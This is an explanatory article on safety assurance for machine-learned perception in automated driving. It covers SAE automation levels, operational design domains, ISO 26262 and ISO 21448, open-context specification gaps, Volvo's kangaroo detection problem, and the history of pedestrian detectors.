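# Machine learning and safety assurance in automated driving: learned functions, missing specifications and the open context

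## The driving task, its software and its safety standards

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose computers do some or all of the driving. Its sensors record the surroundings, its software works out what is there and how to respond, and its actuators steer and brake. Much of the software comes from machine learning, in which engineers fit a program to examples of the behaviour they want because they cannot write that behaviour out as steps. Safety assurance means showing that a product will not expose people to unreasonable risk. Car makers have long done this for systems such as airbags and stability control, whose required behaviour engineers can specify in writing. Much of the difficulty in assuring automated vehicles arises because nobody has managed to write such a specification for tasks like recognising a pedestrian in a camera image.

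### One pedestrian, four stages

Regulators call the work of driving the dynamic driving task. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the United Nations body that sets vehicle standards for many countries, splits the task into operational functions, such as steering and braking, and tactical ones, such as planning a lane change. Most current systems divide this work among separate software modules. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual chain as sensing, perception, planning, control and actuation. Combining control and actuation gives four stages: sensing, understanding, deciding and acting.

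Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, when a woman steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead. In the first step, sensing, cameras record light and colour, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. The computers have not yet identified a pedestrian in these measurements.

In the understanding stage, perception software detects the pedestrian in the sensor data, estimates her position and speed, tracks her from one image to the next and adds her to an environment model, a continuously updated map of free and occupied space. If she walks at 1.4 metres a second, in 2.2 seconds she will be three metres from the kerb, in the middle of the car's lane, when the car arrives.

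How a car should drive depends on more than the geometry of the scene. Ullrich and colleagues compare two scenes with a similar stretch of open road in front of the car. In one, traffic has backed up in the next lane of a motorway, and the car may use the open lane freely. In the other, a school bus is waiting on the left, there is a school on the right, and lessons have just ended. Children may run out from between parked cars, so the legal speed may be too fast. The date also matters, since the street would be much safer on a holiday. Ullrich and colleagues judge that human drivers are still better at combining such information.

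Next the planning software chooses a course. Gentle braking, at 3 metres per second squared, would take 32 metres, which is too far. Braking at twice that rate takes 16 metres, plus about 7 metres that the car covers in the half second before the brakes take effect, for a total of 23. The woman may also notice the car and step back, depending partly on what the car does. According to Ullrich and colleagues, a planner drives more aggressively when its predictions include other people's reactions to the car's plan than when they ignore those reactions. In the acting stage, control software converts the chosen course into a brake command, which the actuators carry out.

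Developers use machine learning mostly in the middle of this chain, to detect and track objects and to predict what other road users will do. It is more accurate at these tasks than older methods, though several simple driver assistance systems work without it. In end-to-end driving, a more radical design, one learned model turns sensor data into a driving path or control commands. Ullrich and colleagues think this design makes the safety questions harder to answer because there are no separate modules to check.

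### Who is driving

How much a software error matters depends on whether a person is there to catch it. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association's standard vocabulary, sorts driving automation into six levels. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains them to the public in terms of who does what:

| Level | SAE's name | Roles while the feature is on |
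|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The person drives; the car may warn or briefly intervene |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The person drives, with help in either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The person drives and supervises, with help in both |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The system drives; the person must take over on request |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system drives within limited areas; the people are passengers |
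| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system drives on all roads and in all conditions; the people are passengers |

The most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the technology is driver assistance, and the person is still driving even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. From Level 3 upwards, it is an automated driving system, which UNECE defines as hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. Only such a system may let the driver disengage. Someone must still be ready to take over at Level 3, but not from Level 4 upwards. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, classifies the robotaxis of the American company Waymo as Level 4.

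A level describes the roles that the designers intended and does not measure quality. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on neglects her role as driver but still has it. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. Automatic emergency braking does not rank above Level 0 because it acts only for a moment.

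A supervising driver makes it easier to assure the safety of an assistance system. UNECE acknowledges that such a system may fail to recognise some conditions and may not be able to follow every traffic rule in every country, and it relies on the driver to compensate. The driver is an imperfect safeguard. UNECE warns that people tend to supervise a system less closely as it improves, and that driver monitoring can detect physical signs of inattention but cannot directly measure whether someone is mentally engaged. Without a supervising driver, though, the software has to handle whatever its developers failed to foresee.

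Developers limit that burden by declaring an operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, uses SAE's definition of the domain as the operating conditions for which the developers specifically designed the system. These can include limits on weather, place, time of day, and the kind of road and traffic. A developer might declare the streets of one mapped city, at up to 70 km/h, without snow. Our pedestrian is inside that domain. But the declaration cannot list everything that can happen on those streets, because the public road is an open context, one that nobody can fully specify in advance.

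### What a camera delivers

A camera image is unstructured input, meaning that nothing in the data marks the people, lanes or signs it shows. A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or about 6.2 million values in total. A pedestrian who fills a patch 40 pixels wide and 100 high accounts for 12,000 of these values, and nearly all of them change when she walks into the shade or opens an umbrella.

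A wheel-speed sensor is much simpler. It counts the teeth of a metal ring that turns with the wheel. If the ring has 48 teeth and the tyre rolls two metres per turn, 480 teeth a second means ten turns a second, so the car is travelling at 20 metres a second. Dirt on the sensor can make the figure wrong, but it is a single figure with a unit and a fixed meaning, and software does not have to detect the wheel to obtain it.

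### Written procedures and learned functions

When the input is something like wheel speed, engineers can write a procedural specification, which states what a function must do for every input, precisely enough to program and to check against. For example, a simplified rule for anti-lock brakes might compare the speed of each wheel with the speed of the car while the driver is pressing the brake. If a wheel is turning more than 20 per cent too slowly, the system releases some of its brake pressure. Once the wheel is back within 10 per cent, the system restores the pressure. Between those two thresholds, it leaves the pressure unchanged. Any pair of speeds leads to a definite instruction, and a second engineer can test whether the program follows it.

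Pedestrians are harder to specify. A first attempt might define a person as an upright shape of a certain height with two legs, but this could miss someone in a wheelchair or a long coat, or a child half hidden behind a parked van. *Complex systems are a challenge for safety* (2021), an article from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, uses pedestrians as an example. It is enormously difficult to define the appearance and behaviour of all possible pedestrians precisely enough for a vehicle to recognise them, so developers train software on large numbers of representative examples.

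What they get is a learned function. People first go through a collection of images and label them, here simply as containing a person or not. The developers then choose a model, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters:

p = f(x, w)

Here x is the image, w is the full set of parameters, and p is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the image contains a person. A working detector also gives the person's position. At the start of training, the parameters are more or less random and the estimates are useless. Training needs a measure of the error in these estimates. A common one is −log p for an image with a person in it and −log(1 − p) for an image without one. If there is a person and the model gives 0.9, the error is about 0.11. If it gives 0.1, the error is 2.30, so the error is largest when the model is confident and wrong.

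The training program works out how the average error E would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts all of them a small step in the direction that reduces it:

new w = old w − η∇E

Here ∇E is that list of sensitivities and η is the step size. After very many repetitions, the error on the training images is usually low. Nobody has written down what a person looks like at any stage. Whatever the model has instead of a description is spread across its parameters, so engineers cannot simply read it off.

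A model may have a low error on its training images because it has fitted peculiarities of those images, so developers also test it on labelled images held back from training. If the model misses the person in 100 out of 10,000 held-out images that contain one, its estimated miss rate is 1 per cent. This estimate applies only to images gathered in the same way as the held-out ones, and it can't be used to predict which image the model will miss next.

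### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a finished system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it does what people need in the real world, regardless of its specification. For example, a test engineer can verify the anti-lock program by feeding in wheel speeds and checking that the brake pressure follows the rule, and the program may pass every time. But on loose gravel, a locked wheel digs in and can stop a car sooner than a rolling one, so a program that follows the anti-lock rule exactly can increase the stopping distance.

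The pedestrian detector is hard to verify because there is no complete written definition of "pedestrian" to check it against. Regulators have a similar problem with whole vehicles. UNECE uses three grades of wording in its requirements for driver assistance. It uses "shall" for what a system can always do, including in every relevant test, "shall aim to" for what circumstances may sometimes prevent, and "shall be designed to" for what an assessor can check more easily by examining the design than by watching the car perform.

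### Faults and insufficiencies

Two international standards address hazards with different causes. ISO 26262 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions in safety-related electrical and electronic systems. These malfunctions can come from random hardware failures, such as a chip burning out, or systematic failures, such as a programming mistake present in every copy of the software. In our example, ISO 26262 would apply if the perception software found the woman and the planner ordered firm braking, but a failed circuit in the brake controller stopped the order from getting through. How well the standard's methods suit learned software is disputed.

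Now suppose that the camera, the computer and the brakes all work as their makers intended, but the woman is carrying a large sheet of plywood. The detector's training data contained few such shapes, so it takes one second longer to recognise her. In that second the car travels another 14 metres, which leaves it 16 metres to stop when it needs 23.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the standard for this kind of hazard. It addresses functional insufficiencies, which are shortfalls in what a system can do or in what its designers specified. The late detection is a shortfall in performance. There would be a shortfall in the specification if the designers had required the car to give way at marked crossings but had forgotten that people also cross elsewhere.

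The standard covers emergency intervention systems and driving automation Levels 1 to 5, where safety depends on situational awareness that comes from complex sensors and algorithms. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, as well as remote assistance to a vehicle if that can create a hazard. ISO does not intend it for airbags or stability control, for which engineers already have methods they trust. The standard has separate chapters for known and unknown scenarios, and ISO expects developers to evaluate the remaining risk from both, although the risk from unknown scenarios is harder to quantify.

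### The safety case

Test results, design reviews and road trials need an accompanying explanation of why they are enough to show that a system is safe. A safety case provides this explanation. BSI's *Safety case* (2023) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. One branch of the argument might contain the claim that the car gives way to pedestrians throughout its operational design domain. It would also include narrower claims about detection range, braking distance and night driving, each with its own evidence, and a reason for thinking that together they support the broader claim.

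On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international one. The regulation is based on a safety case and an audited system for managing safety. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and must keep monitoring it after release. The system must also perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

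Both outlets wrongly expected the regulation to enter into force within about a month. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, a period that is still running in early December 2026. The United States belongs to a different agreement, which has its own version of the rules. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country in that agreement must incorporate the text into its own national regulations.

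## How an open context differs from a closed specification

A safety case has to describe the environment in which the system is meant to be safe, but nobody can completely describe the environment of a driverless car in a city. In 2020 Simon Burton, then a safety engineer at the car parts maker Bosch, and Richard Hawkins of the University of York called such a car an open context system, one whose environment engineers cannot fully specify at design time. Burton gives two possible reasons in the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020). The environment may be too complex and unpredictable to describe, or it may keep changing. More research can help with complexity, but even a thorough description of a street may be out of date by the time the car goes on sale.

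A closed specification describes inputs, conditions and required outputs, and engineers treat that description as complete. A product that meets it counts as correct.

### Anti-lock brakes and city pedestrians

The simplified anti-lock rule compares a wheel's speed with the car's. If each can lie between 0 and 70 metres a second, in steps of 0.1, there are about 490,000 possible pairs, and a computer can test them all in less than a second. The number of possible camera images of 1920 by 1080 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour value, has about 15 million digits. Engineers rarely test every input, so size alone isn't the obstacle. They group the inputs that call for the same treatment and test a few from each group. Two thresholds are enough to group the pairs of speeds, but grouping the images would require a written definition of a pedestrian, which nobody has managed to produce.

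The anti-lock rule also gives one correct response to each pair of speeds. In traffic, the correct response can be a matter of judgement even when the car has recognised everything around it. A man looking at his phone on the kerb may be about to cross or may be waiting for a taxi. The car will block the street if it stops for everyone like him, but it will eventually hit someone if it never does. The law does not settle every case either. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) discusses a car that can get past an obstacle only by crossing a solid centre line. Crossing it is illegal, but other drivers may expect it, and a car that sticks to the rule could cause a rear-end collision.

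The physics of tyres and roads stays the same after the car leaves the factory. Even with new types of tyre or road surface, the anti-lock software's input is still a pair of speeds. City traffic changes more. Burton and colleagues expect new kinds of urban transport to appear, and they expect people to behave differently once automated vehicles are common. For example, pedestrians who learn that driverless cars always stop might start walking out in front of them. The product would then have changed the environment its developers studied.

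A passed test is therefore stronger evidence for anti-lock brakes than for a system that stops for pedestrians. UN Regulation No 13-H, which covers the brakes of cars and light vans, has an annex on anti-lock systems that deals with how much of the available grip a car uses, how it performs on surfaces with different grip, and how testers should choose the slippery surface. Testers can measure grip without relying on the car's own software. When NHTSA studied anti-lock tests of this kind, its equipment included a separate skid measurement system. A car that brakes well on both a slippery and a grippy surface will probably brake well on most surfaces in between. Stopping for two different pedestrians offers no such assurance, because there is no scale on which all other pedestrians lie between those two.

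### Purpose, context and realization

In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) explain why a more diligent team couldn't write the missing specification. Their explanation describes a product in terms of its purpose, its context and its realization. The purpose might be automated driving on a motorway, the context might be German motorways in daytime, and the realization would be the hardware and software that a company builds for the job.

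Nobody can write down the context, the purpose or the realization in full. The context has infinitely many features and interactions. The purpose rests on expectations that people have not put into words. They can often tell what the car should do in a particular situation, but they cannot list all the situations in advance. So they write something general, such as "drive considerately", which two engineers may interpret differently. Even the builders do not fully know the realization, because the behaviour of a complex system depends on how its parts interact.

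The descriptions of the context and the realization also depend on each other. Poddey and colleagues point out that metal structures by the road may matter a great deal to a car that uses radar, while heat radiation may not matter until someone adds a sensor that responds to it. A change in the realization can make a new part of the context relevant, so engineers can't finish describing one before they start on the other.

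Poddey and colleagues then imagine an omniscient observer who can tell whether any combination of purpose, context and realization is valid. By sorting every combination, the observer would draw an explicit boundary between valid and invalid systems. Validation would then reduce to verification, since engineers could check a car against the boundary as they check the anti-lock program against its rule. But nobody can find this boundary, and it would be too intricate to use if they did. Poddey and colleagues therefore ask for a valid system, which carries no unreasonable risk, rather than a perfectly valid one, which would carry no risk at all.

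Their condition for this is easier to follow in simplified notation. Let M be the developers' model of the purpose, context and realization, E the way these actually turn out, and V the set of systems with acceptable risk. The developers need

M ≈ E and E ∈ V

Developers' beliefs must be close to the truth, and the truth must be acceptably safe. Both must still hold when conditions differ somewhat from those expected. But developers have direct access only to M. They have no complete account of E to compare it with, and no complete account of V.

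Every step of development adds assumptions to M. Suppose a company wants its car never to hit a person. An engineer assumes that people in the road are on their feet and writes a requirement to detect anyone standing or walking within 60 metres. Another team collects training images to match the requirement. A programmer, wanting to ignore litter, makes the software discard anything wider than it is tall. Each step seems reasonable given the one before, but the car may now drive over a fallen cyclist lying in the road.

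Poddey and colleagues use the term "deductive gap" for the difference between the starting point of such a step and the effect of its result. Later steps cannot close the gap if each team works only from what the previous team handed over. Someone has to go back to the step that left out the cyclist and redo the work from there.

Tests may also fail to expose the gap. If testers take their cases from the same requirement, they will use people who are standing and walking, and the car will pass. Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument and consider it more harmful than missing evidence, because the test seems to support a false belief. They want developers to state the assumptions behind every step and find evidence for each one. Engineers can record some of these assumptions in a safety contract, which states what a component guarantees if its assumptions hold. After release,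 developers should monitor the assumptions with methods that do not share the model's limitations. If reality differs from the model in a way that no monitor covers, a serious accident may be the first sign of the problem.

### Why data alone do not settle the matter

A developer can measure how often a system fails over a very large sample of driving, but this works only if the sample is representative, meaning that it accurately reflects driving as a whole. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) cites the strict condition that a probability can be measured only if one knows the full range of possible outcomes and the structure that produces them.

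An invented example shows what can go wrong. Take the earlier detector with its miss rate of 1 per cent, or 100 people in 10,000 test images. Of these images, 9,900 show people on foot, and the detector misses 50 of them. The other 100 show people in wheelchairs, and it misses 50 of those too. Outside a hospital where one person in five uses a wheelchair, the expected miss rate is

0.8 × 50/9,900 + 0.2 × 50/100 ≈ 0.104

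or about 10 per cent. The developers can correct for this if they have recorded which images contain wheelchairs. But they will have done so only if they already suspected that wheelchairs mattered. They might equally have needed to record umbrellas, low sun or wet asphalt, and the list depends on the sensors and the software as much as on the street.

Developers cannot draw a random sample from all the situations a car will meet, because most of those situations lie in the future. In theory, such a sample would contain them in roughly the right proportions. Developers instead record past situations, on routes and at times they have chosen, and must then argue that the differences between these and future situations do not matter. Poddey and colleagues conclude that in a changing open context, no sample can be called representative without a valid analysis of purpose, context and realization.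 More data will make an estimate more precise, but it won't provide that analysis.

### The semantic gap

Burton and colleagues use the term semantic gap for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified. Poddey and colleagues use it more narrowly, for the deductive gap that arises when people put things into words. In the broader sense, the gap has three sources.

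The most familiar obstacle to a complete specification is the complexity and unpredictability of the environment. Another is the complexity of the system itself. A city car needs several kinds of sensor to make up for one another's weaknesses, and software to reconcile their data. Its learned components can also behave erratically. Burton and colleagues describe a classifier that gives an object an 83 per cent probability of being a pedestrian. In the next video frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives 26 per cent for a person and 67 per cent for a road sign. It is hard to specify how the rest of the car should respond to such a component.

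The remaining source is the transfer of decisions from people to machines. Car manufacturers did not previously need a requirement for what to do when a ball rolls into the road, because the driver would know that a child might follow. Without a driver, the specification has to include such judgements, even for situations in which no completely safe option is left.

A specification can leave out relevant parts of the open context before anyone has chosen a technology. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an automated car approaches a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The developers have included pedestrians and parked vehicles in the operational design domain and set the goal of preventing collisions with vulnerable road users. But they have not specified that parked vehicles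 create hidden areas where people may be standing. The car drives past too fast to stop in time. If the developers use machine learning, the omission carries over into the training data, which should have contained labelled hidden areas.

Nolte and colleagues use this case to respond to Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee". The Vee is the standard engineering process in which each level of design has a matching level of testing. Nolte and colleagues argue that the open context also breaks it, whatever the technology. Their example supports them, since a team writing every line of code by hand could also have forgotten the hidden areas. They accept that learned components bring further problems, such as inner workings that engineers cannot follow.

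Better record-keeping would narrow the gap somewhat. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a persistent "specification bottleneck", in which safety requirements are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and experts' unspoken expectations. It proposes using large AI models to draft candidate requirements from this material. Consistency checks, evidence and human reviewers would then have to confirm the drafts.

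Some of the gap comes from disagreement, though. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) lists competing objectives and differing views of tolerable risk among the causes of "specification uncertainty". If city officials want traffic to flow and a parent wants cars to crawl past the school, no wording of the requirement can satisfy both.

### Volvo and the kangaroo

In 2017 Volvo's system for detecting large animals was having trouble with kangaroos. Volvo had developed it because of collisions with moose, which happened about 20 times a day in Sweden, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). ITS International's *Kangaroos confusing autonomous vehicles* explains that the system estimated an animal's distance using the ground as a reference point. A kangaroo looked closer when it landed, but in mid-air "it actually looks like it's further away", said David Pickett, Volvo Australia's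 technical manager.

Simple geometry shows why. From a camera at height h above a flat road, an animal's feet appear lower in the picture the closer it is, so software can convert their position in the picture into a distance. But the conversion assumes that the feet are on the ground. If they are at height z, and the true distance is d, the software calculates

d′ = d × h / (h − z)

With the camera at 1.3 metres and the kangaroo 30 metres away, a hop that lifts its feet half a metre gives a calculated distance of about 49 metres. When the animal lands, the figure drops back to 30 metres. The software has little chance of correctly calculating from these figures how fast the car is approaching the animal. Volvo's actual calculation may have been more elaborate, but Pickett describes an error in this direction.

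The developers had mistakenly assumed that a large animal stays on the ground; nothing in the car had broken. The Drive's *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Understand Kangaroos* notes that moose, the test animals in Sweden, tend to stay fairly level with the surface they move on, which hid the weakness. More tests with moose would have increased the developers' confidence without helping them find the mistake. Poddey and colleagues warn about this misleading argument.

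Kangaroos are a common hazard in Australia, where they account for 80 per cent of animal collisions, according to the National Roads and Motorists' Association. The developers missed the problem because of where they had worked and what they had thought to vary. In ISO 21448's terms, hopping was an unknown triggering condition, one that can expose an insufficiency that nobody has yet noticed. It became known when the system encountered kangaroos, and engineers could then begin to work on it. Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical criterion for whether few enough unknown conditions remain. Press accounts explain the kangaroo error but give no failure rates, so they don't show how often it would have led to a crash.

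### Closing the context by declaration

Volvo could have avoided the kangaroo problem by restricting the system to Sweden. Developers make such restrictions when they declare an operational design domain. This one would have worked even though nobody knew why it was needed, but it would not have helped with a deer jumping over a ditch in Sweden.

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, explain that in safety arguments the declared operational design domain often describes the context in which a developer claims that a function is safe. They write that the domain is hard to formalise because people use many different formats and the description has to stay consistent and traceable throughout development and assessment.

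It is also hard to know how much detail to include. If a developer describes a street by ten properties, such as lighting, road surface and traffic density, and allows five values for each, there are already 9.8 million combinations. Burton warns in his University of York article that developers may produce endlessly detailed catalogues and still miss a property or combination of properties that greatly affects safety. The hidden pedestrian in Nolte and colleagues' case is an example of a missed combination, because every object in that scene was on the developers' list. Recalls of deployed robotaxis have since provided real examples of such omissions.

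Restrictions make the remaining problem smaller, but they also make the product less useful. Burton and colleagues mention Level 3 systems that work only on certain stretches of motorway, in limited weather and without overtaking, and Level 4 systems confined to city areas for which the developers have detailed maps and validation data. Burton recommends starting with a narrow set of scenarios in which developers can have high confidence, and widening it as they gather evidence.

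But restrictions can also create hazards. If a system may drive only in good light, the car must measure the light continuously, and it can now fail by measuring wrongly. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) lists a vehicle's need to enforce its own operating limits among the new safety problems that arise when there is no human driver. At Level 3, crossing a limit also means handing control back to a person, which Burton calls inherently risky. If a system has five such limits, and the car crosses each of them once every 50 kilometres on average, at different times, the driver has to take over about every 10 kilometres. A sixth limit is worth adding only if it removes more danger than the extra handovers create. A Level 4 car cannot count on a driver to take over, so it may have to stop at the side of the road, which is not always safe.

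Nolte and colleagues suggest using the operational design domain more modestly, as a record of what the developers have assumed about the world. Such a record can be useful even if it is wrong or incomplete, provided that someone keeps checking it against what happens on the road. They want developers to re-evaluate the risk whenever a failed assumption leads them to underestimate it, and in severe cases to ground the whole fleet until they have dealt with the problem.

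### Whether the difference is only one of degree

Every machine arguably operates in an open world. Even the specification for anti-lock brakes, the model example of a closed one, leaves something out, because the brakes can lengthen the stopping distance on gravel. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that matching a specification to people's intentions is already a general problem with complex systems. Burton and McDermid describe openness as a spectrum. They note that fully autonomous systems already exist on railways and in factories, where the environment is relatively controlled, and that the amount of openness engineers can safely manage will change as their methods improve.

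The usual reply is that the driver deals with what the specification leaves out. An anti-lock system does not have to know what is in front of the car. When a woman steps off the kerb carrying a sheet of plywood, the driver recognises her and brakes, and the software then has to manage four wheels, just as it would for a dog or a fallen tree. A sensible driver also slows down on gravel. The anti-lock function therefore faces only a small part of the street's openness. Poddey and colleagues draw the same contrast between automated driving and a limited assistance function under a driver's constant supervision. Koopman and Widen say that removing the driver dramatically widens the range of safety concerns.

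Identical software can fall on either side of this divide. Ullrich and colleagues give the example of traffic sign recognition, which already uses AI and shows its results to the driver on a head-up display. If it misreads a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h, the driver can look at the street and ignore the display. A car that sets its own speed from the same reading needs another way to detect the mistake.

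The reply does not establish a difference in kind, because supervision is a matter of degree. A Level 2 system that steers and brakes through a city encounters the same pedestrians as a robotaxi, but a driver supervises it. As the driver's attention drops, the software has to handle more of the open context on its own, although the system is still officially Level 2.

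## The case for learning functions that nobody can write down

Safety engineers treat a missing specification as a defect, but it was the reason people who build perception software turned to machine learning. In 2019, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues wrote in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* that learned functions are appealing because a model can infer what it has to do from training data, without a detailed specification.

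People can do some things that they can't explain. Almost anyone can spot a pedestrian at a glance, even from behind, in the rain and half hidden by a van, but hardly anyone can say how they do it. People can still point to the pedestrians in a picture, which is all that labelling the training images requires.

### An attempt at a pedestrian rule

Suppose a programmer tries to write the rule anyway, and suppose she has help. A pair of cameras already gives her the distance to everything in view, so she can turn an object's height in the picture into a real height:

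H = h × d / f

Here h is the height in pixels, d is the distance in metres and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,800, a shape that is 100 pixels high and 30 metres away is 1.67 metres tall. Under her rule, an object is a pedestrian if it stands on the ground, is between 0.9 and 2.1 metres tall, and is no more than 0.6 times as wide as it is tall.

A woman walking across an empty street passes the program's tests. A man in a wheelchair, seen from the side, is about 1.3 metres high and 1.1 metres long, so he fails on proportions. A football mascot in a lion costume is 2.3 metres tall and fails on height. A boy behind a parked car is visible only from the shoulders up, and the visible part is about 40 centimetres tall and doesn't touch the ground. The glass front of a bank reflects a woman on the opposite pavement. Her reflection has the right height and proportions and seems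 to stand on a floor behind the glass, so the program reports a pedestrian where there is nobody.

The programmer can loosen the limits. If the program accepts anything from 0.3 to 2.5 metres tall and up to 1.2 times as wide as it is high, and no longer requires it to touch the ground, it recognises the man, the mascot and the boy. It also mistakes litter bins, postboxes and shrubs for people, and the car brakes for all of them. Or the programmer can keep the limits and add exceptions for people on wheels, people behind things and images in glass. But then the program has to recognise wheelchairs and reflections, and a wheelchair is no easier to define in pixels than a person.

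The program must also find the woman before it can use the formula, and finding her is part of its task. To measure h, it must know which pixel is the top of her head and which is the bottom of her shoe. Sharp changes in brightness don't always mark her outline. If her grey coat matches the asphalt behind it and her white scarf stands out from the coat, the sharpest edge in the picture runs across her neck.

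*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a pedestrian in an image as an emergent phenomenon relative to the pixel values. Emergent phenomena exist on a different level of meaning from their parts and are hard to deduce from them. Shuffling the 4,000 pixels in a patch 40 pixels wide and 100 high would make the pedestrian in it disappear without changing any pixel's colour.

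In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) raise the possibility, drawn from earlier work, that recognising a pedestrian is "inherently unspecifiable". A car that moves among people has to use human categories, and there is evidence that rules can capture such categories only in part, with examples needed for the rest. Salay and colleagues suggest that a standard can require conventional programming where engineers can specify a function fully. For perception they recommend machine learning, with partial specifications where possible. For example, a program can discard false detections using the rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, although a stilt walker in a carnival parade may be taller.

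The claim that nobody can write the function down has to be read narrowly, to mean that nobody has managed to write it without fitting it to examples, or in terms that another person could read and check. One failed rule does not prove that no rule exists, and a trained network is in a sense a written procedure, since an engineer could print out its very long list of multiplications and additions. Decades of attempts by specialists support the narrower claim, which is enough to make the case for learning.

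### What examples supply

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, define the task of perception as a function

T: X → Y

For a detector, X is the set of possible camera images and Y is the set of possible answers, each a collection of boxes around objects. The function T gives the correct answer for every image. The software is another function, C, from X to Y, and a misperception occurs whenever C(x) differs from T(x). Nobody can write down a formula for T, but each labelled image gives T(x) for one x.

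Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the general argument well before deep networks were common. The slides for his textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) list autonomous driving among the software "we can't program by hand". In *Does Machine Learning Really Work?* (1997), he reported that algorithms had already learned to steer vehicles on public highways at 70 miles an hour.

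Mitchell stated the conditions more exactly in a 2006 report, *The Discipline of Machine Learning*. He argued that learning is the better method when an application is too complex for people to design the algorithm by hand and labelled examples are fairly easy to collect. His example was recognising our mother in photographs, which all of us can do but none of us can write an algorithm for. He has since said in his podcast, *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, that people spent fifty years trying to write intelligent programs by hand and discovered about a decade ago that training them was much easier and more successful.

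Both of his conditions have to hold. Developers can collect millions of pictures of people on pavements, but few of a child falling off a scooter in front of a moving car. Burton and colleagues warn that critical situations may be too rare or too dangerous for the training data to represent them well. The detector is then weakest where a mistake would do the most harm, even though a person could easily label the picture.

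There is some direct evidence that a model can learn structure that nobody described to it. Burton and colleagues trained a small image network, SqueezeNet, on CityPersons, a set of street scenes with hand-drawn boxes around the pedestrians. Such a network computes feature maps, which are grids of numbers that are higher wherever the image contains a pattern the network has learned to use. The researchers looked for maps that responded to the lower half of a pedestrian, then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in the 383 test images from Munich and measured the response again.

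A map counted as active if its average value was higher in the lower part of the box than over the whole image. Ten maps were active 80 to 85 per cent of the time with the legs in view, but only 5 to 25 per cent of the time with the legs covered. The network had developed something like a detector for legs, although its training labels were boxes around people.

The same experiment shows a risk in learning this way. A network that relies heavily on legs may do badly when a parked car hides them. An ordinary test that only counts missed and false detections would not reveal the cause. Burton and colleagues suggest that developers could look for such weaknesses in other feature maps and retrain part or all of the network.

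### How much of the detector people write

Older pedestrian detectors were already partly learned, and people later left more of the work to training, though this history is often told as learned software replacing written software.

In 2005 Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs, at the French research institute INRIA, published the best-known hand-designed description of a person's shape. Their program examines a window 64 pixels wide and 128 high. At each pixel it calculates how steeply the brightness changes and in which direction. It divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and, for each cell, totals the change in each of nine directions. Then it adjusts these totals for local contrast, in overlapping blocks of four cells. The window holds 7 × 15 = 105 blocks with 4 × 9 = 36 values each, so the description has 3,780 numbers. It captures the vertical edges of a body and the curve of the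 head and shoulders, and it changes little if the person wears a coat of a different colour.

Dalal and Triggs did not write down which of these numbers indicate a person. They trained a classifier to work that out from examples:

score = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₃₇₈₀φ₃₇₈₀ + b

The φ values are the hand-designed description, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The program reports a person if the score is high enough. A deep network also learns the description itself, in many layers, starting from the pixels.

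Hand-designed features worked well on tidy photographs but much less well on video from a moving car. In 2009, Piotr Dollár and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology released the Caltech pedestrian benchmark, with about 250,000 labelled video frames they had filmed from a car in city traffic. In their 2012 evaluation, the method of Dalal and Triggs missed 68 per cent of the pedestrians who were mostly visible and at least 50 pixels tall. That figure is an average over settings that allow between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image.

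The turning point for deep networks came in 2012, in the ImageNet competition, where programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The runner-up trained classifiers on hand-designed features and failed on 26.2 per cent of the test photographs. A group of deep networks by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, trained on the same 1.2 million photographs, failed on 16.4 per cent. Their winning entry failed on 15.3 per cent, but it used additional training images, so 16.4 per cent is the fairer figure to compare with the runner-up's.

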